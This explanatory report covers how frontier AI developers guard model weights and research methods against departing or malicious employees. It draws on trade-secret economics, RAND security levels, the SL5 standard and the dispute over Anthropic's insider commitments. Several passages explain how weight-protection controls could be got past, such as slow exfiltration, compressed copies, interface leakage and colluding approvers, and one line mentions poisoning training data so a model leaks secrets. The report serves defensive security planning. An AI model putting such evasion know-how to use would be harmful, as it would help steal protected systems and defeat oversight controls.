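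Rønde finds that limited sharing brings the largest benefits when it reduces efficiency only slightly and when competition is neither very tough nor very weak. The second condition makes sense because a rival facing very tough competition earns little even with the secret, so it cannot bid much for it. The leak hardly hurts the original company when competition is very weak.

Some evidence from outside AI suggests that companies behave this way. Andreicovici, Bormann and Hombach found in *Trade Secret Protection and the Integration of Information Within Firms* (2025) that when American states strengthened trade secret law, firms connected more of their sites to a shared management system, particularly where leaks would have cost them more. This is the direction Rønde's theory predicts, although connecting factories and offices to one system is very different from telling researchers how to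 train a model.

The number of people who know a secret also affects q. If each of them has a 5 per cent chance of leaving with it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95ⁿ for n people:

| People who know | Chance that at least one leaves with it | Developer's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 80.6 |
| 50 | 92% | 69.3 |
| 100 | 99% | 68.1 |

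Cutting the group from 100 people to 50 improves the payoff by barely 1, while cutting it from 50 to 10 improves it by more than 11. A developer that removes half the names from a long access list therefore gains very little against this threat, and may slow its research. RAND's compartments apply the same idea of small groups to research teams. The calculation holds d fixed and ignores that colleagues often leave together, which makes at least one departure less likely for the same individual risk.

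### Managers and hierarchies

In Rønde's model, the company chooses freely who learns what. *A Theory of Trade Secrets in Firms* (Zabojnik, 2002) instead assumes a given hierarchy in which each manager knows the secrets of their own level and every level below. This arrangement affects how many secrets a firm should accumulate, how well it should protect them, and how it should set wages at each level. It also gives managers an incentive to overpay their subordinates and overprotect the firm's secrets.

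The example with two informed employees suggests a reason. Suppose one manages the other. The company is better off accepting a loss of 60 than paying 80 to keep them both. But if the secret gets out through the subordinate, the manager's knowledge becomes worthless to rivals, and the manager loses the 40 that the company would have paid. A manager who controls the pay budget would therefore rather spend the 80. A research lead at an AI developer who advises on how secret the team's work should be faces the same temptation. The lead has a personal interest in secrecy as well as an honest belief that the work is important, so it would be sensible for someone outside the team to check the decision.

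Rajan and Zingales (2001), in *The Firm as a Dedicated Hierarchy*, ask how the danger of theft shapes a company's structure. They begin with an entrepreneur who has a source of unusual profits and must give employees reasons to protect it rather than steal it. They predict large, steep hierarchies with promotion by seniority in industries that depend on physical capital. In industries that depend on people's skills, they predict flat organisations with "up-or-out" promotion, where employees either advance or leave, as in many law firms.

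A steep hierarchy can protect a secret because people near the bottom have limited access to it, and because those who stay can expect a larger share of the profits later. This works less well if most of the value is in employees' skills, since they can leave with those skills before then. Making successful employees partners gives them a share of the value they might otherwise take with them.

Frontier AI developers don't fit neatly into either group. They need enormous amounts of physical capital, such as chips and data centres, but they also depend on the skills of relatively few researchers. The need for chips offers some protection, because a researcher who leaves can't make much use of a frontier training method without them. But it offers none if the researcher joins a competitor with its own data centre, and an investor may pay for computing power if the researcher has a good enough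 reputation.

Which of these models is most useful depends on what a developer can control. Rønde's is most useful to a developer that can divide a project cleanly, which is easier for separate pieces of engineering than for research whose results affect one another. Zabojnik's fits better where leads have to see everything, and it mainly addresses who should decide on secrecy and pay. Rajan and Zingales's is more relevant to a start-up, before its hierarchy and system of ownership have settled.

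### Knowledge that comes in

So far, we have treated an employee who changes jobs only as a risk. But developers also hire from one another, so one that loses a method to a competitor this year may gain a better one from the same competitor next year. *High-tech clusters, technology spillovers, and trade secret laws* (Fosfuri and Rønde, 2004) studies this two-way exchange among high-tech firms that locate near one another, which makes it easier for them to recruit staff as well as to lose them.

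Suppose two developers each have a secret the other could use, and when a secret leaks, its owner loses 40 and the recipient gains 55. If staff move freely between them, each developer comes out 15 ahead. If one locks up its secret and continues to hire from the other, it gains 55 and the other loses 40. Each is therefore better off locking up its secret whatever the other does, but if both do, neither gains anything. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it would explain why a company might recruit aggressively from rivals while complaining when they recruit from it. If the loss is 60 and the gain is 40, free movement leaves both developers 20 worse off, so they do better if both lock up their secrets.

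*Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) examined the patents of engineers who had moved from American companies to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to move with them when their expertise was far from what the new employer already knew, and when the new employer was less committed to its own past technology. If the same holds in AI, a developer that is trying to catch up learns more from a hire than one that already uses similar methods. Patents probably capture only part of the effect, because AI developers keep many training methods secret.

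More recently, *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used about 535 million employment records to map moves between companies from 2010 to 2022. It scored each company by its position in the network, giving more weight to hiring from companies that themselves attract many AI workers. A company whose score was one standard deviation higher was worth about 2.3 per cent more the following year, after accounting for the size of its AI workforce, its other staff and its assets.

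That is consistent with learning by hiring but doesn't prove it. Companies with good prospects attract both investors and sought-after engineers, and comparing the same company across years does not entirely remove this problem. Li and colleagues also found that companies whose position improved sharply later gained value relative to similar companies, which strengthens the case somewhat. But their network includes Walmart and General Motors, and a retailer hiring its first machine-learning team probably has more to learn than a frontier developer does.

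Strict secrecy can also make people leave. In the baseline example, spending 5.2 on protection roughly halves the loss from leaks. But if the restrictions annoy researchers so much that q doubles, the expected loss is 19.5 per cent, barely below the 20 per cent expected with no protection. After spending 5.2, the developer ends up with 76.3, less than the 80 it would have had without protection.

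A doubling is an extreme assumption, but researchers seem to care about openness. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists received and found that employers who let scientists publish offered lower salaries. A developer that forbids publication may therefore have to pay more for equally good people. Restricting what people learn has a similar drawback. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models companies that cannot compete on pay and finds that mobile workers choose jobs that build more valuable skills. The paper is about how much work to leave to AI, not secrecy, but a researcher who sees only one small part of a project also has less to learn.

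Making it harder for staff to leave may also weaken their reasons to do good work. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* links stronger secrecy rights for employers to less innovation by inventors. In *Trade Secret Laws, Labour Mobility and Innovations*, Motta and Rønde show that a non-compete can lower effort and profit when the researcher's contribution is crucial, but is worthwhile when the company's investment matters most. Frontier developers fall between these two cases because they invest vast sums in computing but rely on a few researchers whose ideas determine what that computing achieves.

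### Moves and pay among AI developers

Data on AI workers in general show that a few companies attract most of those who change employers, but that the set of leading companies changes quite often. Li and colleagues found that the tenth of companies with the largest inflows received 73.0 per cent of AI moves in 2022, up from 55.8 per cent in 2010. Only 72.6 per cent of the American companies in the most central tenth stayed in that group from one year to the next, compared with 90.5 per cent for moves outside AI. The data end before the hiring race that followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

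The best-known figures for frontier developers come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks employment through online profiles. Its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) estimated that 80 per cent of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78 per cent at Google DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

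If 67 per cent of people remain after two years, about 18 per cent leave each year. If five people know a secret, the chance that at least one of them leaves within a year is about 63 per cent, or 43 per cent at Anthropic's rate. Most people who leave presumably take no files, and some go to universities or retire, so q for stolen documents must be much lower. These figures are closer to the risk that a developer should worry about for knowledge in people's heads.

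Comparable counts for 2026 are hard to find, and individual moves are a poor substitute. In January 2026, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, returned to OpenAI. Another had left for Meta a few months earlier. Moves like these attract attention because the people are prominent, while offers that researchers turn down go unreported.

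SF Standard described some competing offers in 2025 as worth at least $100 million, paid over several years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, but Meta's chief technology officer disputed this. OpenAI responded partly with money. The Verge reported in August 2025 that the company was giving special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, payable over two years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that summer that his company would not match Meta's offers to individual employees because that would be unfair to the others.

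OpenAI's awards fit Pakes and Nitzan's theory well, because the company paid extra to people who probably knew valuable things and made them wait for the money. Moves from start-ups to OpenAI and Meta also fit, since both companies have far more computing power than start-ups to put the newcomers' knowledge to use.

The flow of staff from OpenAI to Anthropic fits the simple theory less well. OpenAI was the larger company, with more customers and computing power, so under that theory it should usually have had more to gain from a given method. Anthropic also kept a larger share of its staff than OpenAI did, although it refused to join the bidding. The obvious explanation is that people care about things other than money, such as a company's approach to safety or the colleagues they work with. If an employee would need an extra 50 to leave a place they believe in, a rival that stands to gain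 40 cannot hire them, and the developer doesn't have to pay for this protection. But the protection can disappear quickly if staff lose faith in the leadership.

Companies usually delay vesting, the process by which employees come to own their shares, to keep people from leaving. But in 2025 OpenAI cut the time new employees wait before their first shares vest from a year to six months, and then abolished the wait, the Wall Street Journal reported that December. Employees therefore lose less by leaving early. This may be consistent with Pakes and Nitzan, since someone in their second month knows few of the company's secrets, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted to attract recruits who had other offers.

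There is less evidence on information sharing. According to xAI's lawsuit, the engineer it accused was one of roughly 20 early engineers on its Grok model and had broad access to confidential information. Rønde's model allows for broad access when dividing up the knowledge would do more harm than good. That may be true of a team of 20 people building one model in a hurry, so xAI's approach may not go against his advice. Testing this explanation properly would require knowing how much each employee could see at several developers, and how much slower the more divided teams worked.

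OpenAI and Anthropic give many technical employees the same title, "member of technical staff", which looks like the flat organisation that Rajan and Zingales expect in businesses built on skill. Rajan and Zingales also expect up-or-out promotion in such businesses, but neither company is known for it, and employees with the same title may have access to different research. Zabojnik's prediction about overpaid subordinates is even harder to check, because that would require records of who proposed each retention award and what the company would have lost without it. No frontier developer publishes such records.

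All of the pay data also combine the price of secrets with the price of talent. A rival may offer someone $100 million for a method they know, or because it expects them to invent the next one. Most secrets go out of date, so an offer for secrets should shrink the longer a researcher has been away from frontier work and depend heavily on which project they worked on, while an offer for talent should depend on neither. The difference matters for budgets because a developer that pays mainly for talent gets some protection for its secrets at no extra cost.

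## Restricting access to model weights

To stop an employee who has decided to copy the weights, a developer has to set up its systems so that few people can access the file and nobody can move it quickly or without leaving a record. Pay can persuade people to stay, but it doesn't prevent copying by someone who has already decided to do it.

### Fewer copies and fewer readers

A single model usually exists in many copies. Training software saves a version at regular intervals, research teams make altered versions to test, and every data centre that serves customers needs its own. RAND treats moving all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a prerequisite for many other controls, because a thief needs only the least protected copy. This stops an employee from taking a forgotten version off a test server. The main drawback is inconvenience, since researchers can no longer load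 a model onto whichever machine is free. A developer can discover that the control has failed only by scanning its storage for weights missing from the official list.

The next step is to cut the number of people who can read the weights. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the developer reduces this number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut was unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. The count should include administrators who could give themselves permission, since they can take the weights as easily as people with official access.

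If only 20 people can read the weights, a developer may struggle to find one who is available when a training run crashes at night. Access limits also tend to weaken gradually, as people change teams but keep their old permissions and temporary access becomes permanent. A developer can catch this by comparing the list of people who may open the weights file with the much shorter list of people who have opened it recently.

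### Using a model without holding the file

Far fewer people need read access to the weights if everyone else can use the model without it. At SL3, RAND recommends that authorised users work with weights only through software that makes copying hard, and that the software's code be as simple as possible. A researcher can then send a question and receive an answer, or submit a training job and receive a report, while the weights stay on the server.

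Access restrictions hinder some research more than others. Interpretability researchers, who study how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, often need direct access to the weights. An interface can run their analysis next to the weights and return only the result, but this makes open-ended exploration harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), a draft of technical requirements for the highest security level, goes further and bans interactive coding wherever software can read the most sensitive weights. All code there must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it runs, so a researcher used to trying ten small changes in an afternoon will get through far fewer.

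An interface can release more than its designers intended. If a debugging function returns a model's internal numbers in bulk, a patient user can rebuild the weight file piece by piece. A user can also imitate the model by training a second one on many of its answers. RAND's SL3 measures include a limit on queries per login. Warning signs include an account that sends far more queries than its owner's project needs, or a job that returns much more data than similar jobs.

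A few tasks, such as moving weights to another data centre or installing new code, still need more direct access. Two-party authorisation prevents anyone from doing these tasks alone. A developer can enforce it by splitting a cryptographic key between two people so that neither part works without the other. Thiergart and colleagues require at least one approver of an operation on weights to hold the highest of five internal clearances.

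The protection gained by requiring a second person to approve access depends on how carefully that person checks. Suppose one employee in a hundred would steal the weights given the chance. The chance that both people in a random pair would do so is then 1 in 10,000. But if approvers accept half of all requests without reading them, the chance that a random requester is dishonest and succeeds is about 1 in 200. Warning signs include approvals that arrive within seconds, a lack of any refusals, and the same two people always approving each other's requests. Rotating the approvers makes collusion harder. The main drawback is waiting for a second person, which is worst in an emergency.

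### Limiting how fast data can leave

An egress limit caps how fast data can leave the protected network by any route. The trillion-parameter model from the first section takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the time a thief needs to copy it out. The last column shows the same model with each weight rounded to fit in half a byte.

| Limit | 2-terabyte file | 500-gigabyte version |
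|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |

Limiting outbound bandwidth slows the theft of model weights. A transfer that would finish overnight at 1 gigabit per second takes half a year at 1 megabit per second, by which time the developer may have replaced the model. RAND places these limits at SL4 and recommends enforcing them in hardware, since an administrator can change a software setting.

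Compression weakens a limit on outbound data because a thief doesn't need a perfect copy. Rounding the weights to lower precision cuts the transfer time to a quarter. Developers also train smaller models to imitate their large ones, and copying a 50-gigabyte model of this kind would take less than five days even at 1 megabit per second. The developer therefore has to base the limit on the smallest version worth stealing and apply it to all outbound connections combined. If ten data centres each hold the model and each allow 1 megabit per second, a thief who can reach all of them can take a different tenth from each and finish in 18.5 days.

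The limit needs alarms because it only delays a thief. Under a 10-megabit limit, an employee who uses a tenth of the allowance can copy the weights in 185 days if nobody notices, and plenty of employees stay in a job longer than that. An alarm that detects only sudden bursts of traffic isn't enough, because copying this slowly may look like background traffic throughout. The alarm has to add up what each account and machine has sent over several months. Thiergart and colleagues call for this kind of running total alongside the limit, although they regard the limit as the protection that still holds if detection fails. The limit provides that protection only if the transfer takes longer than the weights remain worth stealing.

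A limit on outgoing data also limits how many people can use the model at once. A token of text takes about 4 bytes, so 1 megabit per second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, enough for 600 people who each receive 50 tokens a second. That could be plenty for a research team. But a public service sending text at that speed to a million simultaneous users needs 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate someone could copy out the 2-terabyte file in under three hours.

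This may explain some of the heated disagreement among RAND's experts. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to it, and both groups could be right about different systems. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the system. They suggest reducing those outputs, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

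Legitimate transfers above the limit have to go on encrypted drives, which makes the people who handle the drives and their keys more attractive targets for thieves. A network connection that stays close to its limit for days is a warning sign, as is a growing list of exemptions. A developer can test these controls by trying to smuggle out a worthless file the same size as the weights.

### Encrypting weights while a model runs

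Ordinary encryption protects model weights on disk or in transit, but a chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model. While the model runs, an administrator of the host computer might be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing prevents this by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware that the rest of the computer cannot read. The chip must send signed proof of its identity and the software it is running before it receives the decryption key.

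In 2024, RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing, which protects data while it is being processed, was the right next step, though the technology was not yet ready for production. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in March 2026. Nvidia's Blackwell chips relied partly on a protected area in the computer's main processor, and chip makers' security claims did not cover physical attacks on the hardware. A thief might also combine several permitted operations, each harmless alone, to get the weights out. Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is a chip that checks the order of its tasks, which researchers demonstrated in a 2024 design called Ascend-CC. The other is to allow chips to run only bundles of operations that have been verified in advance.

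Developers have to ask chip makers for such features years ahead, and their engineers find it harder to diagnose faults when they cannot inspect the memory. Developers also still have to trust some insiders. Encryption stops administrators from reading the weights, but someone who can approve code for the protected area could approve a program that writes them out, so approval also needs two people.

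A successful attack on this control may go unnoticed, because reading a chip's memory need not create an entry in any access log. The visible warnings are chips that fail to prove what software they are running. Botched updates will probably explain most of these failures, so they are tempting to ignore.

### Logs and outside tests

Logs help a developer find out who copied weights. They do not block copying, but an employee who knows about them may not try it. Logs are of little use if a thief can edit them. Each entry can include a short code calculated from the entry before it, so that changing one entry makes all the later codes wrong. The developer also needs to send a copy to a machine that a different team runs, because a thief with full control of the log could recalculate the codes. At SL4, RAND adds hardware protection for the logs and automatic searches for unusual patterns.

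Logging slows research very little, but somebody has to read the logs. As of 19 October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* set a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders. The company calls this "eyes on everything". The main sign of failure is a gap in the records, such as a server that stops reporting for an hour or an entry showing that someone opened the weights without a matching approval.

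Developers can't rely on any of these controls until somebody has tried to get past them. RAND expects outside reviews from SL2 upward. At SL3, it expects an elite, well-funded external team to have access to designs and code, and to include insider attacks in its tests. A good test would give the team an ordinary researcher's account and ask it to try to steal a dummy weights file. At SL4, developers should also run repeated manual and automated attempts to steal the weights.

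Such tests take up engineers' time and give outsiders detailed knowledge of the company's weaknesses. A series of clean reports may mean that the defences are good or that the developer kept the testers away from its most important systems. Red-teaming may also test something other than the security of the weights. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its goal of "world-class internal red-teaming" early, but that work tested the filters that stop users from getting help with biological weapons, so it is not evidence about whether an employee could take the weights.

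### RAND's benchmarks for insiders

RAND's 2024 benchmarks are the origin of the levels that developers and outside experts now use. Each level includes the measures below it. These are the ones that bear most directly on insiders:

| Level | Main measures against insiders |
|---|---|
| SL2 | All copies on a limited number of monitored systems; outside security reviews. Insiders are not yet among the threats it should stop |
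| SL3 | Fewer people with access; interfaces that resist copying; approval by more than one person; an insider threat programme; outside tests of insider attacks; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing; protected logs; time for review before sensitive actions take effect; no personal devices near the weights; repeated attempts to steal them as a test; four independent layers |
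| SL5 | Weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users; supervision of everyone who enters; no back-up way to recover keys; eight independent layers |

Multiple layers of security protect against insiders less than their number suggests. If each layer has a 10 per cent chance of failing and they fail independently, all four layers in a four-layer system fail once in 10,000 attempts. But an administrator who manages three of them has to defeat only the fourth. The layers are therefore independent only if they use different technology and different people run them.

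The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and differed over details at SL3. Above SL3, they disagreed about the basics. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Departing employees mostly fall under SL3, so this dispute matters less in their case unless a foreign government is helping them.

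### The SL5 Standard

In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from frontier developers, is trying to make it achievable. *Security* (2025), a talk one of the task force's leaders gave that May, described a group of about 40 people who wanted to give American developers the option of SL5 within three years. By March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard, the technical group had grown to 100 and the target was 2028 or 2029. The SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), an edition updated on 4 June, has 43 controls.

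The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It covers only the measures that developers need to start years in advance, such as new buildings and chips. Its central idea is the "Weight Enclave", an isolated area inside a network that itself has no outside connections. Each enclave occupies a single site, runs only approved code and has a hardware limit on outgoing data. Experiments that do not need direct access to the weights run elsewhere on the protected network.

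These rules would greatly change daily work. People may use the network only from a secure room, normally windowless, where the standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones. Two authorised people must be present at all times. Only people with the top clearance, which the standard describes as being for custodians of weights, may enter without an escort. A developer would have to give many ordinary researchers that clearance or assign them escorts, and either would make it harder to keep the trusted group small.

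Thiergart and colleagues concede that the standard could also make training across several sites infeasible, because enclaves cannot connect directly to one another and large transfers between them have to go by encrypted drive. They doubt that private background checks are good enough against a hostile state, and suggest that developers may need government help. The acknowledgements name security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not mean that they or their companies endorse the standard.

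Anthropic has provided some of the best evidence on whether isolation is practical, and its view of isolation became noticeably more favourable between May and October 2026. In May, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October, it had built prototypes and run real workloads in them to measure the loss of productivity, and it planned to move some systems that run models into isolated environments soon. The update does not give a figure for that loss, and Anthropic had not built matching physical security.

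### What developers have promised

Developers describe their security commitments so differently that the commitments are hard to rank. Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels. The September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security in line with SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. RAND's SL2 does not cover insiders, so a model could meet the first threshold without the framework recommending that it be protected from the company's own staff.

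For models with "high" capabilities, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 instead listed types of control, including several layers of defence, access limited to what each job requires, and audits by outside firms. The list leaves more room for judgement about how strong each control has to be.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, also from 2025, only a core research team could access a "high" risk model and only a small number of experts could access a "critical" one, with protection against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Of these commitments, Meta's most directly limits the number of people with access, although Meta did not say how many experts that would be.

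xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 claimed that its security was sufficient to stop a motivated "non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. An employee leaving for a competitor fits that description. Taken literally, this is a stronger claim about insiders than Google DeepMind's SL2 recommendation, but xAI attached much less detail to it. If its allegations against its former engineer are true, at least its protection of know-how had gaps.

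All four documents are policies that the developers themselves can change. Anthropic changed its policy in 2025, which led to an unusually detailed public argument about which insiders a developer should have to stop.

### The dispute over Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The policy promised that these models would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and internal employees.

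On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to exclude "sophisticated insiders", defined as insiders who had lasting access to systems that process model weights or who could request temporary access. The new footnote also excluded insiders working for a state. In the change log on the policy's page, Anthropic calls this a minor revision and notes that the earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

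Eight days later, Anthropic put the standard into effect for its new model, Claude Opus 4. To critics, the company seemed to have weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. The change also matters for departing staff, because the standard no longer covered the engineers who ran the servers. It still covered the employees least able to take the weights, such as an accountant who would first have to find a way into the servers.

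A second argument concerned other companies' staff. Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to large cloud providers, some of which compete with it. One critic argued that if an executive at one of these companies approved a theft, its engineers could use their physical access to the machines to extract the weights. Since Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage, the critic thought it was probably breaking its own policy. He thought such a theft unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6 per cent that any of three large providers would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year.

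An Anthropic employee replied that he had understood "insiders" to include people outside the company with access. The critic found this reading unnatural. He had imagined 50 to 100 sophisticated insiders, and estimated that this reading would raise the number to between 2,000 and 3,000.

The size of this group matters even if almost everyone in it is honest. If each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attempt is about 7 per cent with 75 people and 92 per cent with 2,500. The 1 in 1,000 figure is only an illustration, and an attempt may fail, but a policy that does not cover the larger group misses far more of the risk than one that does not cover the smaller group.

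The employee then narrowed his reading, saying he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves. He did not know why the policy referred to systems that process the weights. On this reading, the standard did cover cloud workers who could reach the machines but had no permission to read the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against these workers, but he said that the decision was not his and that he did not know all the details.

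A defender of the company's position pointed out that Amazon's staff have no means of reading customers' data on its Nitro servers, and that the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps in that claim. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to the hardware have often found ways around such protections. NCC Group's review is good evidence that the design stops an ordinary administrator from misusing an account, but weaker evidence that it stops a team that can take the machine apart. Thiergart and colleagues found that chip makers' security claims do not cover that kind of attack.

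The employee also defended leaving some insiders out. He argued that a company has its own reasons to keep the group with access small and carefully vetted. At ASL-3 he was mainly worried about terrorists, and he thought protection against opportunistic theft would stop them. This is a reasonable argument about priorities, but it does not make the original wording clear, and he said he would push to clarify it in the next version. He had also come to doubt that a policy should go into so much detail.

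Anthropic's policy became less detailed in 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), announced on 24 February, began a new series, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company itself will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. For models that can automate its researchers' work, it also plans ambitious security projects and the logging described above.

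Anthropic uses stronger language about insiders in its recommendations for the industry. It thinks that once AI can automate research, developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. It also recommends protection against theft at roughly SL4. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

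Much of this has little to do with an employee who takes weights to a competitor. The recommendation on insiders is about catastrophic harm, which such a theft might not cause. Anthropic also says that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights. That makes sense for preventing a catastrophe, but a developer protecting a commercial secret will want to defend it against well-regulated rivals too.

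GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It also raised the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. The insider dispute supports the first point, because Anthropic's precise wording in 2025 allowed outsiders to argue that it had broken a promise. A general commitment to maintain protections is much harder to break.

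### Checks and estimates of the level reached

Independent evidence that developers have kept their promises is much harder to find than the promises themselves. Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its Risk Reports once its models can automate research. These reports describe the dangers of its models and the protections in place. A reviewer could find weak arguments in them, but this would not test the protections as an attempt to steal the weights would. No frontier developer appears to have published an outside auditor's finding that its protection of weights meets a particular RAND level.

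Outsiders have made rough estimates instead. In February 2024, Ladish predicted that companies would end up at SL3, or SL4 in some cases. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 analysis, puts frontier companies at broadly SL3. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, an undated Institute for Security and Technology page about the group behind the standard, says that current best practice falls short of SL5 and probably won't reach it before AI can automate AI research.

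These estimates are compatible, but an industry-wide estimate of SL3, the level that should stop insiders, could hide large differences between companies. A company can also be at SL3 in most respects while too many of its engineers can still read the weights. Meeting Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is not the same as reaching SL3. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop a disgruntled employee who has access to the weights, a threat Anthropic excluded from its standard in May 2025.

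## Limiting who knows which research methods

A researcher can leave with a training method in their head even if the developer has perfect control of the weights file. A developer can limit what each person learns by dividing its know-how into compartments, each open only to a named group of people. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a detailed guide to this approach for RAND. It sets out five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), each meant to stop the corresponding class of attacker defined in RAND's 2024 work on protecting weights.

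The new levels add to the protections for weights, partly because someone who has a model's weights can work out some of the methods behind it. A developer can still aim for different levels for weights and know-how, for example level 4 for weights and ISL2 for know-how if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights.

### How RAND arrived at its levels

In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco with ten experts, and ten more took part remotely in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts and searched the literature for past cases of espionage and stolen intellectual property. The experts judged which of 44 routes to a developer's know-how each class of attacker could use, and how well various security measures would block them. The researchers adjusted the levels where the attackers looked stronger than the defences,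 or the reverse.

RAND's 2024 report had already listed 38 of the 44 routes. The six new ones are:

- former employees
- drawing secrets out of staff in ordinary conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding cameras or microphones inside it
- reading someone's screen over their shoulder
- tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets

Most of these would be useless for stealing weights, but a photograph of a whiteboard can give away a method.

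The experts considered former employees a feasible route for every class of attacker, even an amateur with a few days and $1,000. This is plausible because hiring someone or asking a friendly question takes no hacking skill. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees might not even realise that something they know is a secret. But their only example is a man whom American prosecutors accused of uploading a technology company's confidential information before he left to start his own firm. That example involves copying, which a developer has some chance of detecting, rather than information a former employee simply remembers.

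The ratings have clear weaknesses. The panel was small and consisted mostly of security specialists, with only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so it was better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much guarding them would harm research. The experts gave yes-or-no answers, which the researchers combined into a five-point scale. The report does not include the full scores it promises, so readers can't tell which judgements were nearly unanimous and which were close. The experts also rated whether an attack was feasible, not how often it happens.

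### What makes a method hard to guard

Small ideas are generally harder to guard than large ones. A researcher can describe a new way of wording prompts in a few sentences, while a complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A secret also gets harder to keep as more people need it for their work.

A single method also tends to exist in several places, from code to people's memories, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues don't match particular controls to particular kinds of method. Locking away the code does little to protect a method if the explanatory slides are still in a shared folder.

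Some methods are visible to outsiders. Anyone who used the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could see the basic idea, though not how to train one. Developers gain little by keeping staff from discussing what customers can already see. A subtle change to the training process may leave no sign in the finished model, so secrecy can protect it for longer.

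A method is also worth more to a thief if it works easily with other models and hardware, and if it has a long shelf life, which ends when a better method replaces it or a competitor discovers it independently. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to train language models to a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a method that halves the computing power needed for training gives a developer a lead of roughly eight months.

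Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to guard. Their example is the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Workshop participants pointed out that an idea this important was also compact enough that it could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is the main reason the report relies on compartments and doesn't just recommend stronger protection for a few famous secrets.

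### Compartments from ISL1 to ISL5

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that greatly reduces the computing power needed for training. Dr. Chen, a researcher on the data team, wants to know how the savings depend on the training data, because her team is deciding what data to prioritise. If the company has no compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and Dr. Chen downloads it to her laptop.

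At ISL1, the company has good ordinary security, such as encrypted messages and secure logins. Staff also sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts in which they promise not to reveal secrets, specifically including research methods. But any employee can read any team's files, so Dr. Chen opens the training team's recipe and still knows all of it if she leaves for a rival the following month.

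**ISL2** introduces an informal need-to-know rule. Dr. Chen asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends a summary of how the savings vary with the data. The summary is enough for her work, and she never sees the recipe. This costs very little, but it depends on managers remembering to say no. RAND describes ISL2 as a light burden that many developers may already have accepted, but also as a real departure from the open culture at many organisations. Both can be true if the technology is inexpensive but changing habits is hard.

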